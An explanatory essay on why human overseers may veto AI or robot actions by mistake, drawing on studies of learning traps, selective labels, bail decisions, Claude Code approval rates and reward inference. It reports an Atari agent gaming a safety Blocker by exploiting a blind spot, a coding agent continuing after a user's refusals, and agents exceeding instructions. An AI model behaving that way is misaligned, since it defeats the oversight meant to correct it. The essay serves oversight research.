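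Hayes and colleagues let people watch whole blocks of another player's choices. Nearly 40% escaped their own wrong rule when the player followed the correct one, and around 30% did when the player followed a different wrong rule. So a colleague who approves what an operator vetoes could prompt the operator to reconsider, even if the colleague is also partly mistaken. But the participants still had to approach bees they believed would sting them, and most either never did so or never found the full rule.

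### When protection gets the credit

In the trust game, people learned nothing about the strangers they refused. People in fear experiments face a different obstacle. They can see that nothing bad happened and still learn little from it.

Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, taught volunteers to expect an electric shock after a signal and to prevent the shock by pressing a button. The researchers then presented the signal without any shock. One group could still press the button, while a control group could not. Later, the researchers took the button away and presented the signal again. The control group's fear had faded, but the other group still rated a shock as likely, and their skin responses also indicated that they expected one.

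Both groups had experienced the signal without a shock, but those who had the button could credit the button for their safety. An overseer can likewise credit the vetoes for months without an accident, and the fewer accidents the warehouse has, the better the vetoes will seem to work. Van Dis, Krypotos and colleagues (2022) conclude from similar research that safety behaviour towards harmless things can maintain a belief in a threat and even strengthen it.

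Partial protection seems to interfere less with learning. *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* (2018) compared protection that ruled out the threat with protection that only reduced it. Complete protection prevented participants from unlearning their fear in both experiments. In the second, where partial protection made the threat less severe, several participants unlearned the fear and others did not. A veto is complete protection, while a net under the shelf would be partial, since the stack could still fall and the operator would see whether it did. Some operators might still credit the net for a safe outcome.

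### Rare disasters pull the other way

Learning from experience can also make people less cautious. They often give too little weight to rare events, because a small sample usually contains none. Suppose a bad bracket causes an accident once in a hundred retrievals. After 20 retrievals each, 82% of operators will have seen no accident, and many will overconfidently conclude that the shelf is safe. The other 18% will have seen at least one and may become too cautious ever to approve again. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* describes how learners can come to seek risk when an option's payoffs are skewed towards rare, large losses.

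Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, compared the two tendencies. In one task, 42 students in Kyoto each chose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One always gave 3 points. The other gave 4 points 80% of the time and otherwise nothing, for a slightly higher average of 3.2. Someone who relies on a few recent results will usually see the 4 and prefer the risky button, while someone who reacts strongly to a zero will switch to the safe one.

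In earlier experiments by Barron and Erev, people chose the risky button 63% of the time, which suggested that reliance on small samples had a stronger influence than the hot stove effect. Fujikawa's students chose it only 48% of the time, and he concluded that the two matter about equally. But because the experiments had different participants, comparing them can't show how much of the drop came from the hot stove effect. Individual students also varied widely. Five of the 42 pressed the risky button, which was the better one, at most once in 400 choices, and one pressed it every time.

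Fujikawa also points out that the clearest evidence that people underweight rare events comes from experiments that show them the payoffs of options they did not choose. So although full feedback corrected cynicism about strangers and nearly eliminated the bee trap, it could make an overseer too relaxed about a rare hazard. The number of clean runs needed to rule out such a hazard is a separate calculation.

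### Fear of a particular kind of harm

More feedback won't remove every fear. The psychologist Paul Slovic reported in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that the public's ratings of a hazard depend heavily on dread, which is strongest for harms that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Experts' ratings followed expected deaths more closely. Someone who dreads a collapse that could crush a colleague, like the operator who valued a toppled stack at −3000, might accept that it is very unlikely and still veto.

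Slovic also argued that trust is easier to destroy than to build. For *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), he asked students how various pieces of news about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its management, and bad news changed their trust more than good news did. The students saw both kinds of news, so missing feedback cannot explain the difference. An overseer with a complete record might therefore still react more to one accident than to many runs without one. Slovic noted that distrust also discourages the contact that could restore trust, as in the hot stove effect. An overseer may veto out of dread and so lose the chance to find out how likely the harm is.

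### How firm the evidence is

Learning traps have the most consistent experimental support. Groups in New York and Sydney have reproduced them with hundreds of people, mostly online, and the traps have consistently been rare when people get full feedback. How common they are depends on the task. About half of the participants fell into the trap in the experiments by Budiono and colleagues, which used four features and a heavier penalty, compared with 21.3% in the random-order version by Liu and colleagues.

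People's low opinion of strangers is also well established, and not just among students. Fetchenhauer and colleagues cite studies in the United States and Europe, with children and older people, and found the same error in all 51 seminars they held with senior managers of an international bank. The evidence that one-sided feedback sustains this error is thinner, because the experiment that tested it had 120 participants. *Inaccurate Stereotypes From Adaptive Exploration* (2021) adds support from a related subject. In its two online experiments with 2,404 people, selective exploration was enough to give participants a biased impression of social groups.

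The basic hot stove effect is well established mathematically, but laboratory results have been mixed. Denrell does cite field data suggesting that it helps explain how company executives take risks. In the fear experiments, complete protection consistently blocked learning, but *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* describes the wider evidence on safety behaviour as inconsistent.

The stakes were small in almost all of these experiments. A sting cost 10 cents, and a point in Kyoto was worth 0.3 yen. Larger losses might well make the trap worse. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which the trap was much less common when the losses were small and the rare outcome was a large gain. Overseers at work also have advantages that participants lacked, such as training and weeks in which to reconsider. But they have to answer for accidents, while nobody is likely to blame them for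 preventing a good retrieval. None of these experiments put a person in charge of a machine, so their percentages can't be used to estimate how often real overseers get stuck.

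## Checking whether vetoes are hiding a mistake

An overseer's approval log can't show whether its vetoes were justified, because it records harm only from the actions it approved. Suppose an overseer approved 600 of 1,000 requests, and 9 of the approved actions caused harm, a rate of 1.5%. The 400 vetoed actions might have caused harm 2% of the time or 80% of the time, and the log would look the same.

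D'Amour ran into this problem while consulting for a microloan company that wanted to test an AI system on old applications (*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, 2025). The repayment records could show which loans should have been refused, but not which refused applicants would have repaid.

Doctors know a version of this as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors give the definitive test only to patients they select. Similarly, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that a lending algorithm's accuracy on approved applicants is a misleading guide to its accuracy on all applicants.

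### A more useful record

An overseer can make a later check much easier by writing down a few things at the time of each decision:

| Entry | How a reviewer can use it |
|---|---|
| The proposal, as the overseer saw it | To group similar requests, and to spot prompts that were too vague to judge |
| The overseer | To compare people who handle similar requests |
| The stated reason | To tell a worry about this shelf from a general rule or a dread of accidents |
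| The estimated risk | To compare estimates with results |
| Later evidence | To add an inspection, a result from another site or an accident that nearly happened |

Vetoed actions have no results, but an overseer's risk estimates can still be checked against the results of approved actions. If the overseer gave the 600 approved actions an average risk of 10%, about 60 should have caused harm, but only 9 did. Overseers mostly approve the actions they consider least risky, so if these estimates are far too high, the estimates for vetoed actions are worth rechecking. Those estimates might still be right, because the vetoed actions may have had clearer warning signs.

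Later evidence will often be somebody's opinion. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates predictions for patients whose neurological recovery nobody could observe because of decisions about their treatment. It compares the predictions with experts' guesses of what would have happened, and keeps these patients separate from those with known outcomes. A mechanic's opinion of a vetoed shelf could likewise go into the log, marked as an estimate.

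Agreement between overseers is weaker evidence. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using it to make up for missing outcomes. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, object that this relies on strong assumptions about the accuracy of past decisions. They instead collect the missing outcomes through a limited number of deliberate approvals. If five operators veto a sound shelf because they all heard about the same accident, treating their agreement as evidence would count the same false belief five times.

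With software agents, the log should also cover what happened after the veto. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on using another approach. A reviewer who saw only the refusals would wrongly assume that the agent had stopped.

### A strict overseer and a lenient one

Two overseers who differ in strictness can reveal some of what a single log hides. Suppose a warehouse sends 1,000 similar requests at random to each of two operators:

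| | Strict operator | Lenient operator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 900 | 300 |
| Harms | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Harm rate | 1.5% | 2% | 3% |

If the lenient operator approves everything the strict one would, the lenient operator's 900 approvals consist of 600 that both would approve and 300 that the strict one would veto. The 600 should produce about 9 harms, as they did for the strict operator. That leaves 9 harms among the other 300, or 3%.

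The operator in the original warehouse example broke even at a 34% chance of a hazardous shelf, which means harm in about 30% of retrievals. With those payoffs, vetoing the 300 was a mistake on average.

If a harm is 50 times as bad as a success is good, however, the break-even rate falls to just under 2%, and the strict operator does better. The extra 300 approvals gain 291 and lose 450, while the strict operator's 600 approvals gain 591 and lose 450.

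The 3% is also an average. Ten very dangerous retrievals could account for all 9 harms, so a reviewer should read the stated reasons before dismissing all 300 vetoes. And with so few harms, chance alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 6%. That range is precise enough to compare with 30% but not with 2%.

Neither log contains outcomes for the 100 or so requests that both operators would veto. Those requests could all be harmless or all disastrous. If the operators learned their caution from the same accident, their shared mistake will be among these requests, and this method cannot detect it.

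### What the bail studies found

The method comes from studies of bail, where researchers know outcomes only for defendants whom judges release before trial. Judges differ in leniency, and some courts assign cases to them roughly at random.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, used these differences to test algorithms against judges. Their technique, contraction, starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, since their outcomes are known. Suppose those judges released 90% of defendants. An algorithm picks the riskiest of the released defendants to jail until 80% of all defendants remain free. The researchers then count how many of those still free failed to appear in court or otherwise misbehaved, and compare the result with that of judges who released 80%. The technique can't test an algorithm that would release 95%, because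 nobody knows what the additional defendants would have done.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this reasoning to about 758,000 New York City cases. In their simulations, an algorithm's choices could cut pretrial failures such as missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing failures. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the range of predicted risk, including many whom the algorithm rated as fairly safe, rather than just the next-riskiest defendants. In a later study of New York judges, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

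*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on nearly 1,900 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of them, chosen at random, the judge received an algorithm's risk score and recommendation. The recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following them automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble if released without it.

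These results are compatible. The Wisconsin score is a simple formula based on nine facts about the defendant's age and criminal history, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on a large set of local cases. The two projects also studied different courts. Together they support the idea that cautious decision-makers sometimes restrict the wrong people, but they don't show that a machine is probably right when its output conflicts with a veto.

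### How the comparison can fail

Random assignment is the easiest condition to break. If the senior operator gets the awkward loads, or the robot learns to send doubtful requests to whoever tends to approve them, the difference in harms between operators partly reflects the different requests they received. The reviewer also needs a complete count of harms. If a retrieval weakens a shelf and the shelf collapses a month later, the collapse may never be linked to the approval of that retrieval.

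The outcome of an approved action must not depend on who approved it. For example, a lenient operator who walks over to watch each grasp may prevent accidents that would happen if they stayed at a desk. One approval also must not affect the next, as it would if a toppled stack closed the aisle.

The assumption that the lenient operator approves everything the strict one would is harder to check, because each request normally goes to only one of them. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (Mungan, 2026) shows that it tends to fail when decision-makers differ more in skill than in their initial leanings. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A skilled operator misjudges 10% of the dangerous requests and 10% of the harmless ones, and a less skilled operator misjudges 30% of each. The skilled operator approves 820 requests, of which 10 cause harm, while the less skilled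 one approves only 660, of which 30 cause harm.

Subtracting one log from the other would then give 160 extra approvals with minus 20 harms. A negative number of harms is impossible, so the error would be obvious, but a milder mixture of skill and caution could produce a believable wrong answer. Mungan points to a study of chest X-rays in which the radiologists who more often diagnosed pneumonia in healthy patients also missed it in more sick ones. In another study, of judges who vote in panels and so give several opinions on each case, the assumption may have failed in between 4% and 11% of cases.

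In the strict-and-lenient example, the conclusion holds even with such failures. At worst, the lenient operator would have vetoed exactly the 9 retrievals that caused harm for the strict one. All 18 of the lenient operator's harms would then come from the 309 requests that only the lenient operator would approve, a rate of 5.8%. That is nearly double the original estimate but still far below 30%.

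Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid this assumption by proving that when cases go at random to two groups of decisions, a researcher can calculate the difference in the groups' errors without knowing either group's total. Here, the two operators' random groups should contain about the same number of dangerous requests. The strict operator had 9 fewer harms, so it must have vetoed 9 more dangerous requests than the lenient operator. But it vetoed 300 more requests overall, so it also made 291 more needless vetoes. A warehouse can therefore weigh 291 lost retrievals against 9 harms, even if each operator would veto some requests that the other would allow.

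Combining logs can also shrink the unknown part. D'Amour explains how Ben-Michael and colleagues do this when they assess an AI system that has never made live decisions. In the example with unequal skill, the reviewer can tell from the skilled operator's log that at least 810 of the 1,000 requests are harmless, and from the other log that at least 30 are dangerous. That leaves 160 unclassified, compared with 180 using the skilled operator's log alone.

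The most direct check is to show a sample of requests to both operators separately and let only one answer take effect. The reviewer then learns how often the operators disagree and which requests both would veto. The outcomes of those vetoed requests would still be unknown, but a mechanic could start with the shelves they involve. However, an operator who knows an answer won't count may give it less thought.

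### Evidence the overseer never saw

A warehouse with only one operator can't compare operators. *Efficient Causal Decision Making with One-sided Feedback* (Chu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, which uses existing records instead of new trials. It relies on a shadow variable, a recorded fact that is related to the outcome but doesn't help predict the decision once the outcome and the other relevant facts are known.

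Suppose the robot has a vibration sensor whose readings the operator never sees. Among approved retrievals, the sensor read "loose" on 80% of the shelves that turned out bad and 10% of those that turned out sound. It also read "loose" on 17% of the vetoed shelves, which is what we would expect if about 10% of them were bad, since 80% of 10% plus 10% of 90% is 17%. The reviewer can therefore estimate the risk of the vetoed retrievals without running any. The full method of Chu and colleagues also handles outcomes that vary in size, such as a bank's profit on a loan.

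The estimate is less reliable when the sensor is less independent of the operator. If rust both sets off the sensor and alarms the operator, sound but rusty shelves will be common among the vetoes, and the estimate will be too high. The records alone may not reveal this error. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly finds that if a decision-maker sees information missing from the records, researchers can determine only a range of answers unless they add assumptions.

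Chu and colleagues also require every kind of case to have some chance of approval. If an operator vetoes every fast grasp, there are no results to show how the sensor behaves when one goes wrong. The method can therefore help when an overseer vetoes too often, but not when the overseer has banned an action completely.

### Growing trust in coding agents

The best public data on how people oversee AI agents come from coding. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked users by default to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn is a stretch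 of work between the user's messages.)

This pattern fits caution that fades as people see results. A new user who approves each step sees what it does, and after enough good outcomes may stop checking every step and intervene only when something looks wrong. Anthropic favours this explanation. If it's right, these users have largely escaped the trap, because their early caution meant approving steps slowly, which still produces evidence.

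But the figures could look the same if nobody had changed their mind. For example, 20 of 100 new users might auto-approve everything from the start, while the other 80 never do. If all 20 keep using the product but only 30 of the 80 do, the share of auto-approvers rises from 20% to 40%. The experienced users were certainly unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

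Experienced users may also have different tasks, and Anthropic notes that harder tasks would naturally require more interruptions. Interruptions also aren't usually vetoes over risk. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. To separate learning from these other explanations, a researcher would have to follow the same people, including those who later quit, on similar tasks.

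Anthropic also argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The length of the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

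Even if agents can do more than users let them do, that doesn't show that vetoes are mistaken. Anthropic contrasts its turn lengths with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That estimate assumes a 50% success rate in tests where failure has no real consequences, and it measures how long a person would need, not how long the model runs. Anthropic warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable. A user could correctly believe that an agent can do a job half the time and still refuse to let it work on a live database. None of these figures measures what would have happened if a refused action had been allowed.

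### Overseers who approve almost everything

More recent evidence suggests that people who supervise software agents more often make the opposite mistake, approving actions they should refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

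The fall in refusals looks more like fatigue than growing trust. Someone who has learned from results should approve harmless actions more quickly but keep refusing dangerous ones, and these testers became more likely to approve a dangerous action. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise warns that repeated approval may come from habit or a need to keep moving. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic used the result to promote an automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant prompts lead to unsafe approvals but points out that the automatic reviewer would still let 11% through.

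People without a software background also approve too readily. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its instructions. One group could set standing rules in advance, but chose "ask me" for 114 of its 140 rules. The agent then carried out 148 actions that went beyond the request, 133 of which participants had personally approved. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents damaging files, either because users had switched off the prompts or because the prompts didn't explain what a command would do. These reports can't show how often users refused harmless commands, because people only report damage that happened.

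A high approval rate doesn't mean the few refusals are sound. A person can approve 97 of 100 prompts without reading them and refuse the other three because of an old, mistaken fear. Users are more selective about plans. They reject 39% of those that Claude Code presents, and nobody knows how many of the rejected plans would have worked.

Developers can easily treat such refusals as correct. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test set of 52 dangerous actions that the company built for an early version of its automatic reviewer. The actions came from sessions where an employee had denied them or someone had flagged them afterwards. If an employee had denied a harmless action and nobody noticed during labelling, a reviewer that correctly allowed it would have scored lower.

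Researchers could adapt the planted-command experiment to look for this kind of error. Alongside the dangerous command, they could show testers one they know is harmless but that looks alarming, such as a command that deletes temporary files the next run recreates. The share of testers who refused it would measure needless vetoes directly, without anyone having to run a command whose effects were in doubt.

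## Telling an overseer's beliefs apart from their values

Someone who refuses to let an agent delete harmless temporary files may think the files contain something important, or may know what they are and dislike letting software delete anything. A reward learner has to work out which explanation is right, because it will apply what it infers about people's values to other tasks.

### Two operators who give the same veto

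In the warehouse, approving a retrieval gains 430 if the shelf is sound and loses some amount L if it is hazardous. An operator who puts the probability of a hazard at p expects approval to be worth

V = 430 × (1 − p) − L × p

The operator is more likely to veto when V is lower. A common model sets the probability of a veto at 1/(1 + e^(βV)), where β measures how consistently the operator acts on V. The operator's beliefs and values affect the decision only through V, so an observer can infer their combined effect from a veto, but not the effect of either one separately.

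Suppose operator A believes there is a 40% chance of a hazard that would cause a loss of 840, while operator B believes there is a 20% chance of a hazard that would cause a loss of 2,000. Approval has an expected value of −78 for A and −56 for B, so both prefer to veto. With β at 0.02, A would veto 83% of the time and B 75%.

Watching the operators for longer may not help. Each is inclined to veto when the odds of a hazard, multiplied by the harm, exceed the benefit. A's odds are 2 to 3, which gives a product of 560, and B's are 1 to 4, which gives 500. If the benefit varied from order to order, a learner could eventually discover that A starts to favour approval at a benefit of 560. But a 1% chance of a hazard with a harm of 55,440 would give the same product, so the learner still couldn't tell whether A thinks hazards are likely or has an extreme dread of accidents.

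The learner can tell A and B apart by asking each whether they would approve if an inspection had shown that exactly 30% of such shelves are hazardous. At those odds, approval would be worth +49 to A and −299 to B. If B accepts the stated odds and still refuses, B can't be refusing because of an overestimate of the risk.

The learner can also fix the harm instead. Somebody could clear the aisle and load the shelf with goods of known price, so that a hazardous retrieval would cost 840 whichever operator was on duty. A would still veto, but B would now approve:

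| Situation | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Own belief and own values | Veto (−78) | Veto (−56) |
| Hazard stated to be 30% | Approve (+49) | Veto (−299) |
| Harm fixed at 840 | Veto (−78) | Approve (+176) |

The learner could also recover A's exact numbers by varying the benefit in the 30% question. A would start approving at a benefit of 360, and the stated odds are 3 to 7, so the harm must be 360 × 7/3 = 840. Dividing A's everyday product of 560 by 840 gives odds of 2 to 3, or a 40% chance of a hazard.

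Real answers are harder to interpret. An operator told to assume 30% may still be thinking of last month's accident, and people may be bolder in a hypothetical case than on the warehouse floor. Operators also answer inconsistently. With β at 0.02, A would approve in the 30% case 73% of the time and B only 0.3% of the time. A single approval would therefore favour A's values over B's by almost 290 to 1, but a single refusal would favour B's by less than 4 to 1, so a learner that gets a refusal should ask again in another form. If the operator logged a risk estimate, the learner can also get the missing belief directly from that.

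### When the learner assumes that the overseer knows the facts

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's goals from their behaviour. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) point out in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that most of its methods assume the person understands how their actions affect the world. Overseers with false beliefs don't fit this assumption.

Suppose the robot's sensors show that the chance of a hazard is really 1%, and the learner assumes that A knows this. Approval is then worth 425.7 − 0.01 × L, so a veto makes sense only if L is more than 42,570, about fifty times the harm A has in mind. Further vetoes won't expose the learner's error, because someone who feared the hazard that much would behave just as A does.

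The learner then uses this value in other tasks. It would give up more than 2,100 on A's behalf to avoid a 5% chance of the same harm in another aisle, whereas A would give up 42. It might slow every robot that works near a rack, or order inspections that A would consider a waste of money.

The learner can also make the opposite mistake. If it assumes that B shares A's values, it can explain B's veto only by supposing that B puts the hazard above 34%. B's actual estimate is 20%, which may be accurate. The learner would then treat a difference in values as a false belief to correct, and a learner that gains from approvals has an incentive to explain vetoes this way.

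### Inferring a mistaken picture of the world

Reddy and colleagues infer a person's beliefs and goals in separate steps. They start with tasks whose goals they already know, and search for beliefs about the world that would make the person's actions nearly optimal. Then they hold those beliefs fixed and infer the person's goals in new tasks. Fixing the harm at 840 to infer an operator's beliefs follows the same principle.

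In their model, a person chooses an action with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the long-run reward the person expects from it. Q depends on the known reward and on where the person thinks each action leads. The algorithm adjusts its estimate of those beliefs until the observed actions are as probable as possible.

A single known task is not enough to identify someone's beliefs, because if they always head for the same target, their behaviour fits even the absurd belief that every move leads straight there. Seeing them head for several targets rules this out, because one set of beliefs has to explain all the routes. In the warehouse, a learner would need to see an operator judge several retrievals with different known stakes.

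Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people who had mixed up the direction controls in a grid of 49 squares, so that pressing "left" might move them down. A standard method inferred the wrong goals when it assumed these people understood the controls, but inferred accurate goals when it used the beliefs the new algorithm had recovered. A rival method that estimated beliefs and goals together did better than chance but much worse than this two-step approach. Reddy and colleagues connect this to Armstrong and Mindermann's theoretical result about how hard it is to deduce both a person's rationality and their goals from behaviour.

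They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game where the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players acted as though gravity were weaker than it was, and they often crashed. The beliefs that best explained their play matched a slower version of the game. The researchers used these beliefs to work out where a player expected each input to take the craft, and had the computer choose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

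The improvement suggests that the inferred beliefs were roughly right, although nobody could check them directly. These beliefs were simple, and in the continuous tasks the researchers described them with at most seven numbers. An operator's beliefs about racks, loads and robots would be much harder to capture.

This kind of assistance would be unacceptable for vetoes, because the computer replaced the player's input with the action the player seemed to want. In the warehouse, this would mean running a vetoed retrieval because the operator would supposedly approve it if they knew more. A learner can still use an inferred belief to choose what to ask, or to suggest that somebody inspect the bracket, while the retrieval stays stopped.

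### How much a rough model helps

No learner will know an overseer's beliefs exactly, but the warehouse numbers suggest that even a rough idea is valuable. A really believes 40% and puts the harm at 840. The table shows the smallest harm that would explain A's veto, depending on what the learner thinks A believes:

| Hazard that the learner thinks A believes in | Smallest harm that explains the veto | Multiple of A's real value |
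|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42,570 | 51 |
| 5% | 8,170 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 3,870 | 4.6 |
| 20% | 1,720 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 1,003 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 645 | 0.8 |

A learner that moves its guess from 1% to 10% removes most of the error, even though the new guess is still far from the truth. The remaining risk is near the top of the table. A harm that almost never happens has little effect on the expected value of approval, so the learner has to exaggerate the harm's severity enormously to explain a veto.

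In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this relationship more generally and found both a negative and a positive result. The negative result concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any model of a person and any set of observed actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose real reward is far from the one the learner infers, with a squared error more than half the largest possible value. The construction is contrived, though, because this person departs from the model at precisely the actions in the data.

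The good news requires the person's behaviour to respond smoothly to their values. More exactly, the logarithm of each action's probability must be strongly concave in the numbers that describe the reward, with a curvature of at least c. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the person's real choices are from the model's predictions, averaged over the situations the person gets into. (D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.) A better model of the person lowers this ceiling on the error.

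Hong and colleagues also prove an upper bound on D that is proportional to the size of a person's false beliefs about how the world works. The bound includes the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This factor is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99, so the guarantee may be very weak for people who look far ahead. The curvature c can also be a problem. In the veto model above, c is proportional to the square of the hazard probability, so it is 1,600 times smaller at 1% than at 40%, other things equal.

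In their experiments, the errors were mild. They simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go astray in a grid, or who misjudged the thrusters in Lunar Lander. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually, and less than proportionally, as the mismatch between person and model increased. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, who again failed to allow for gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. The more closely the learner's model resembled this program, the more accurately the learner inferred where the landing pad was.

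These results assume that a perfect model of the person would single out one correct reward. One veto can't single out a reward, because even a learner that knows A's belief is 40% can conclude only that the harm is more than 645.

### Crediting feedback to what the overseer believed

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) ask when feedback from a mistaken person is enough to recover what that person wants. One of their motivating cases is an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and praised it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A learner that treats the praise as approval of what the hand actually did will reward hovering near balls, but it can reward grasping instead if it has information about what the people thought they saw.

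The model describes each outcome by a list of features, such as "good pick" and "collapse", and gives each feature a value to the person. The person's feedback is the sum of these values, each weighted by how strongly the person believes the feature is present. If the learner knows these beliefs, it can solve for the values.

Suppose operator A gives every proposal a score equal to its expected value. A's score for the fast grasp is −78, and the learner knows that A sees a 60% chance of a good pick and a 40% chance of a collapse. If g is the value of a good pick and h the harm of a collapse, then

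0.6g − 0.4h = −78

which has many solutions. Now suppose A gives a slower grasp with the same possible outcomes a score of 303, because A thinks its risk is only 10%. This adds a second equation, 0.9g − 0.1h = 303, and the only solution to both is g = 430 and h = 840. The learner has recovered A's values even though A may be wrong about both grasps.

If A thought every grasp had a 40% risk, further scores would only repeat the first equation. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if no such ambiguity remains. A model is guaranteed to be complete if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations the person believed they were judging. The model can therefore be complete even if the person is wrong about many cases, as long as their beliefs vary enough between cases.

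In one of their examples, a reviewer rates four pieces of code. One piece has a security hole, but the reviewer misses it and doesn't think any other piece has one. The ratings therefore contain no information about how the reviewer feels about security holes, and even a reward that favours holes fits the ratings perfectly. Adding a fifth piece with a hole that the reviewer notices removes the ambiguity, even though the reviewer still misses the first hole. However, the learner has to know which hole the reviewer noticed.

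A person's exact belief model is hard to know, but Lang and Forré show that the learner can manage without it if it has a complete model flexible enough to represent everything the true one can. They suggest building this model from the internal representations of a large AI model. To mimic a person's blind spots, a developer might prompt the AI to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version of it. They describe this step as speculative and report no experiments. Their main analysis also treats feedback as exact scores, whereas a veto shows only that a score was too low.

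### Copying the vetoes instead

A developer can avoid these questions by training a system to copy the overseer's vetoes without explaining them. The clearest example is the Blocker, a classifier that took over from the human overseer in the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues. Two of the researchers acted as overseers, and the games were slowed down so that they could check every frame and the action the agent was about to take. Whenever an overseer blocked an action, a safe one replaced it and the agent received a penalty.

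Once the Blocker closely matched the person on decisions it had not been trained on, the person stopped watching and the game returned to full speed.

| Game | What the overseer blocked | Result with the Blocker in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
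| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain by dying. A death at the right moment let it repeat the first level, where points were easier to earn. An early Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It went to the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker apparently failed to detect the danger, and waited for the Coyote to catch it. The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames of training data for wrong labels, spent twenty minutes correcting them, and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell by a factor of 20.

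The human work in Pong took about four hours. Saunders and colleagues break this down into 0.8 seconds per frame, 166 frames for each catastrophic one, and 120 catastrophic examples. If only one frame in 100,000 had been catastrophic, collecting the same number of examples would have taken 110 days. Because rare dangers take so much human time to teach this way, developers have a reason to reuse a Blocker on new agents, as the researchers did in Pong.

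Suppose a warehouse trained a Blocker on operator A's vetoes. If A read an inspection report the next week and lowered their estimate of a shelf's risk from 40% to 1%, the Blocker would keep vetoing, because it was trained on A's earlier decisions and doesn't update when A learns something new. If the warehouse installed the Blocker on new robots, it would also keep them away from the shelf, even though A now considered the shelf sound.

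People would also find and fix missed dangers more often than needless blocks. In Road Runner, missed dangers led to deaths, and the researchers found the bad labels by investigating them. A needless block causes no accident to investigate. Saunders and colleagues also set the Blocker's threshold to accept extra blocks in order to miss fewer catastrophes. They suggest starting with a low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the task. That would reveal needless blocks that make the task impossible, but not ones that only make it slower.

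The researchers also could not have stopped using the Blocker once the agent had learned. When they removed the blocks and kept only the penalties, the agents still caused occasional catastrophes. In Pong, the evidence suggested that agents forgot what they had learned about the danger after avoiding it for long enough. This is a good reason to keep a justified block in place, but it also means that there is no natural point at which to remove a mistaken one.

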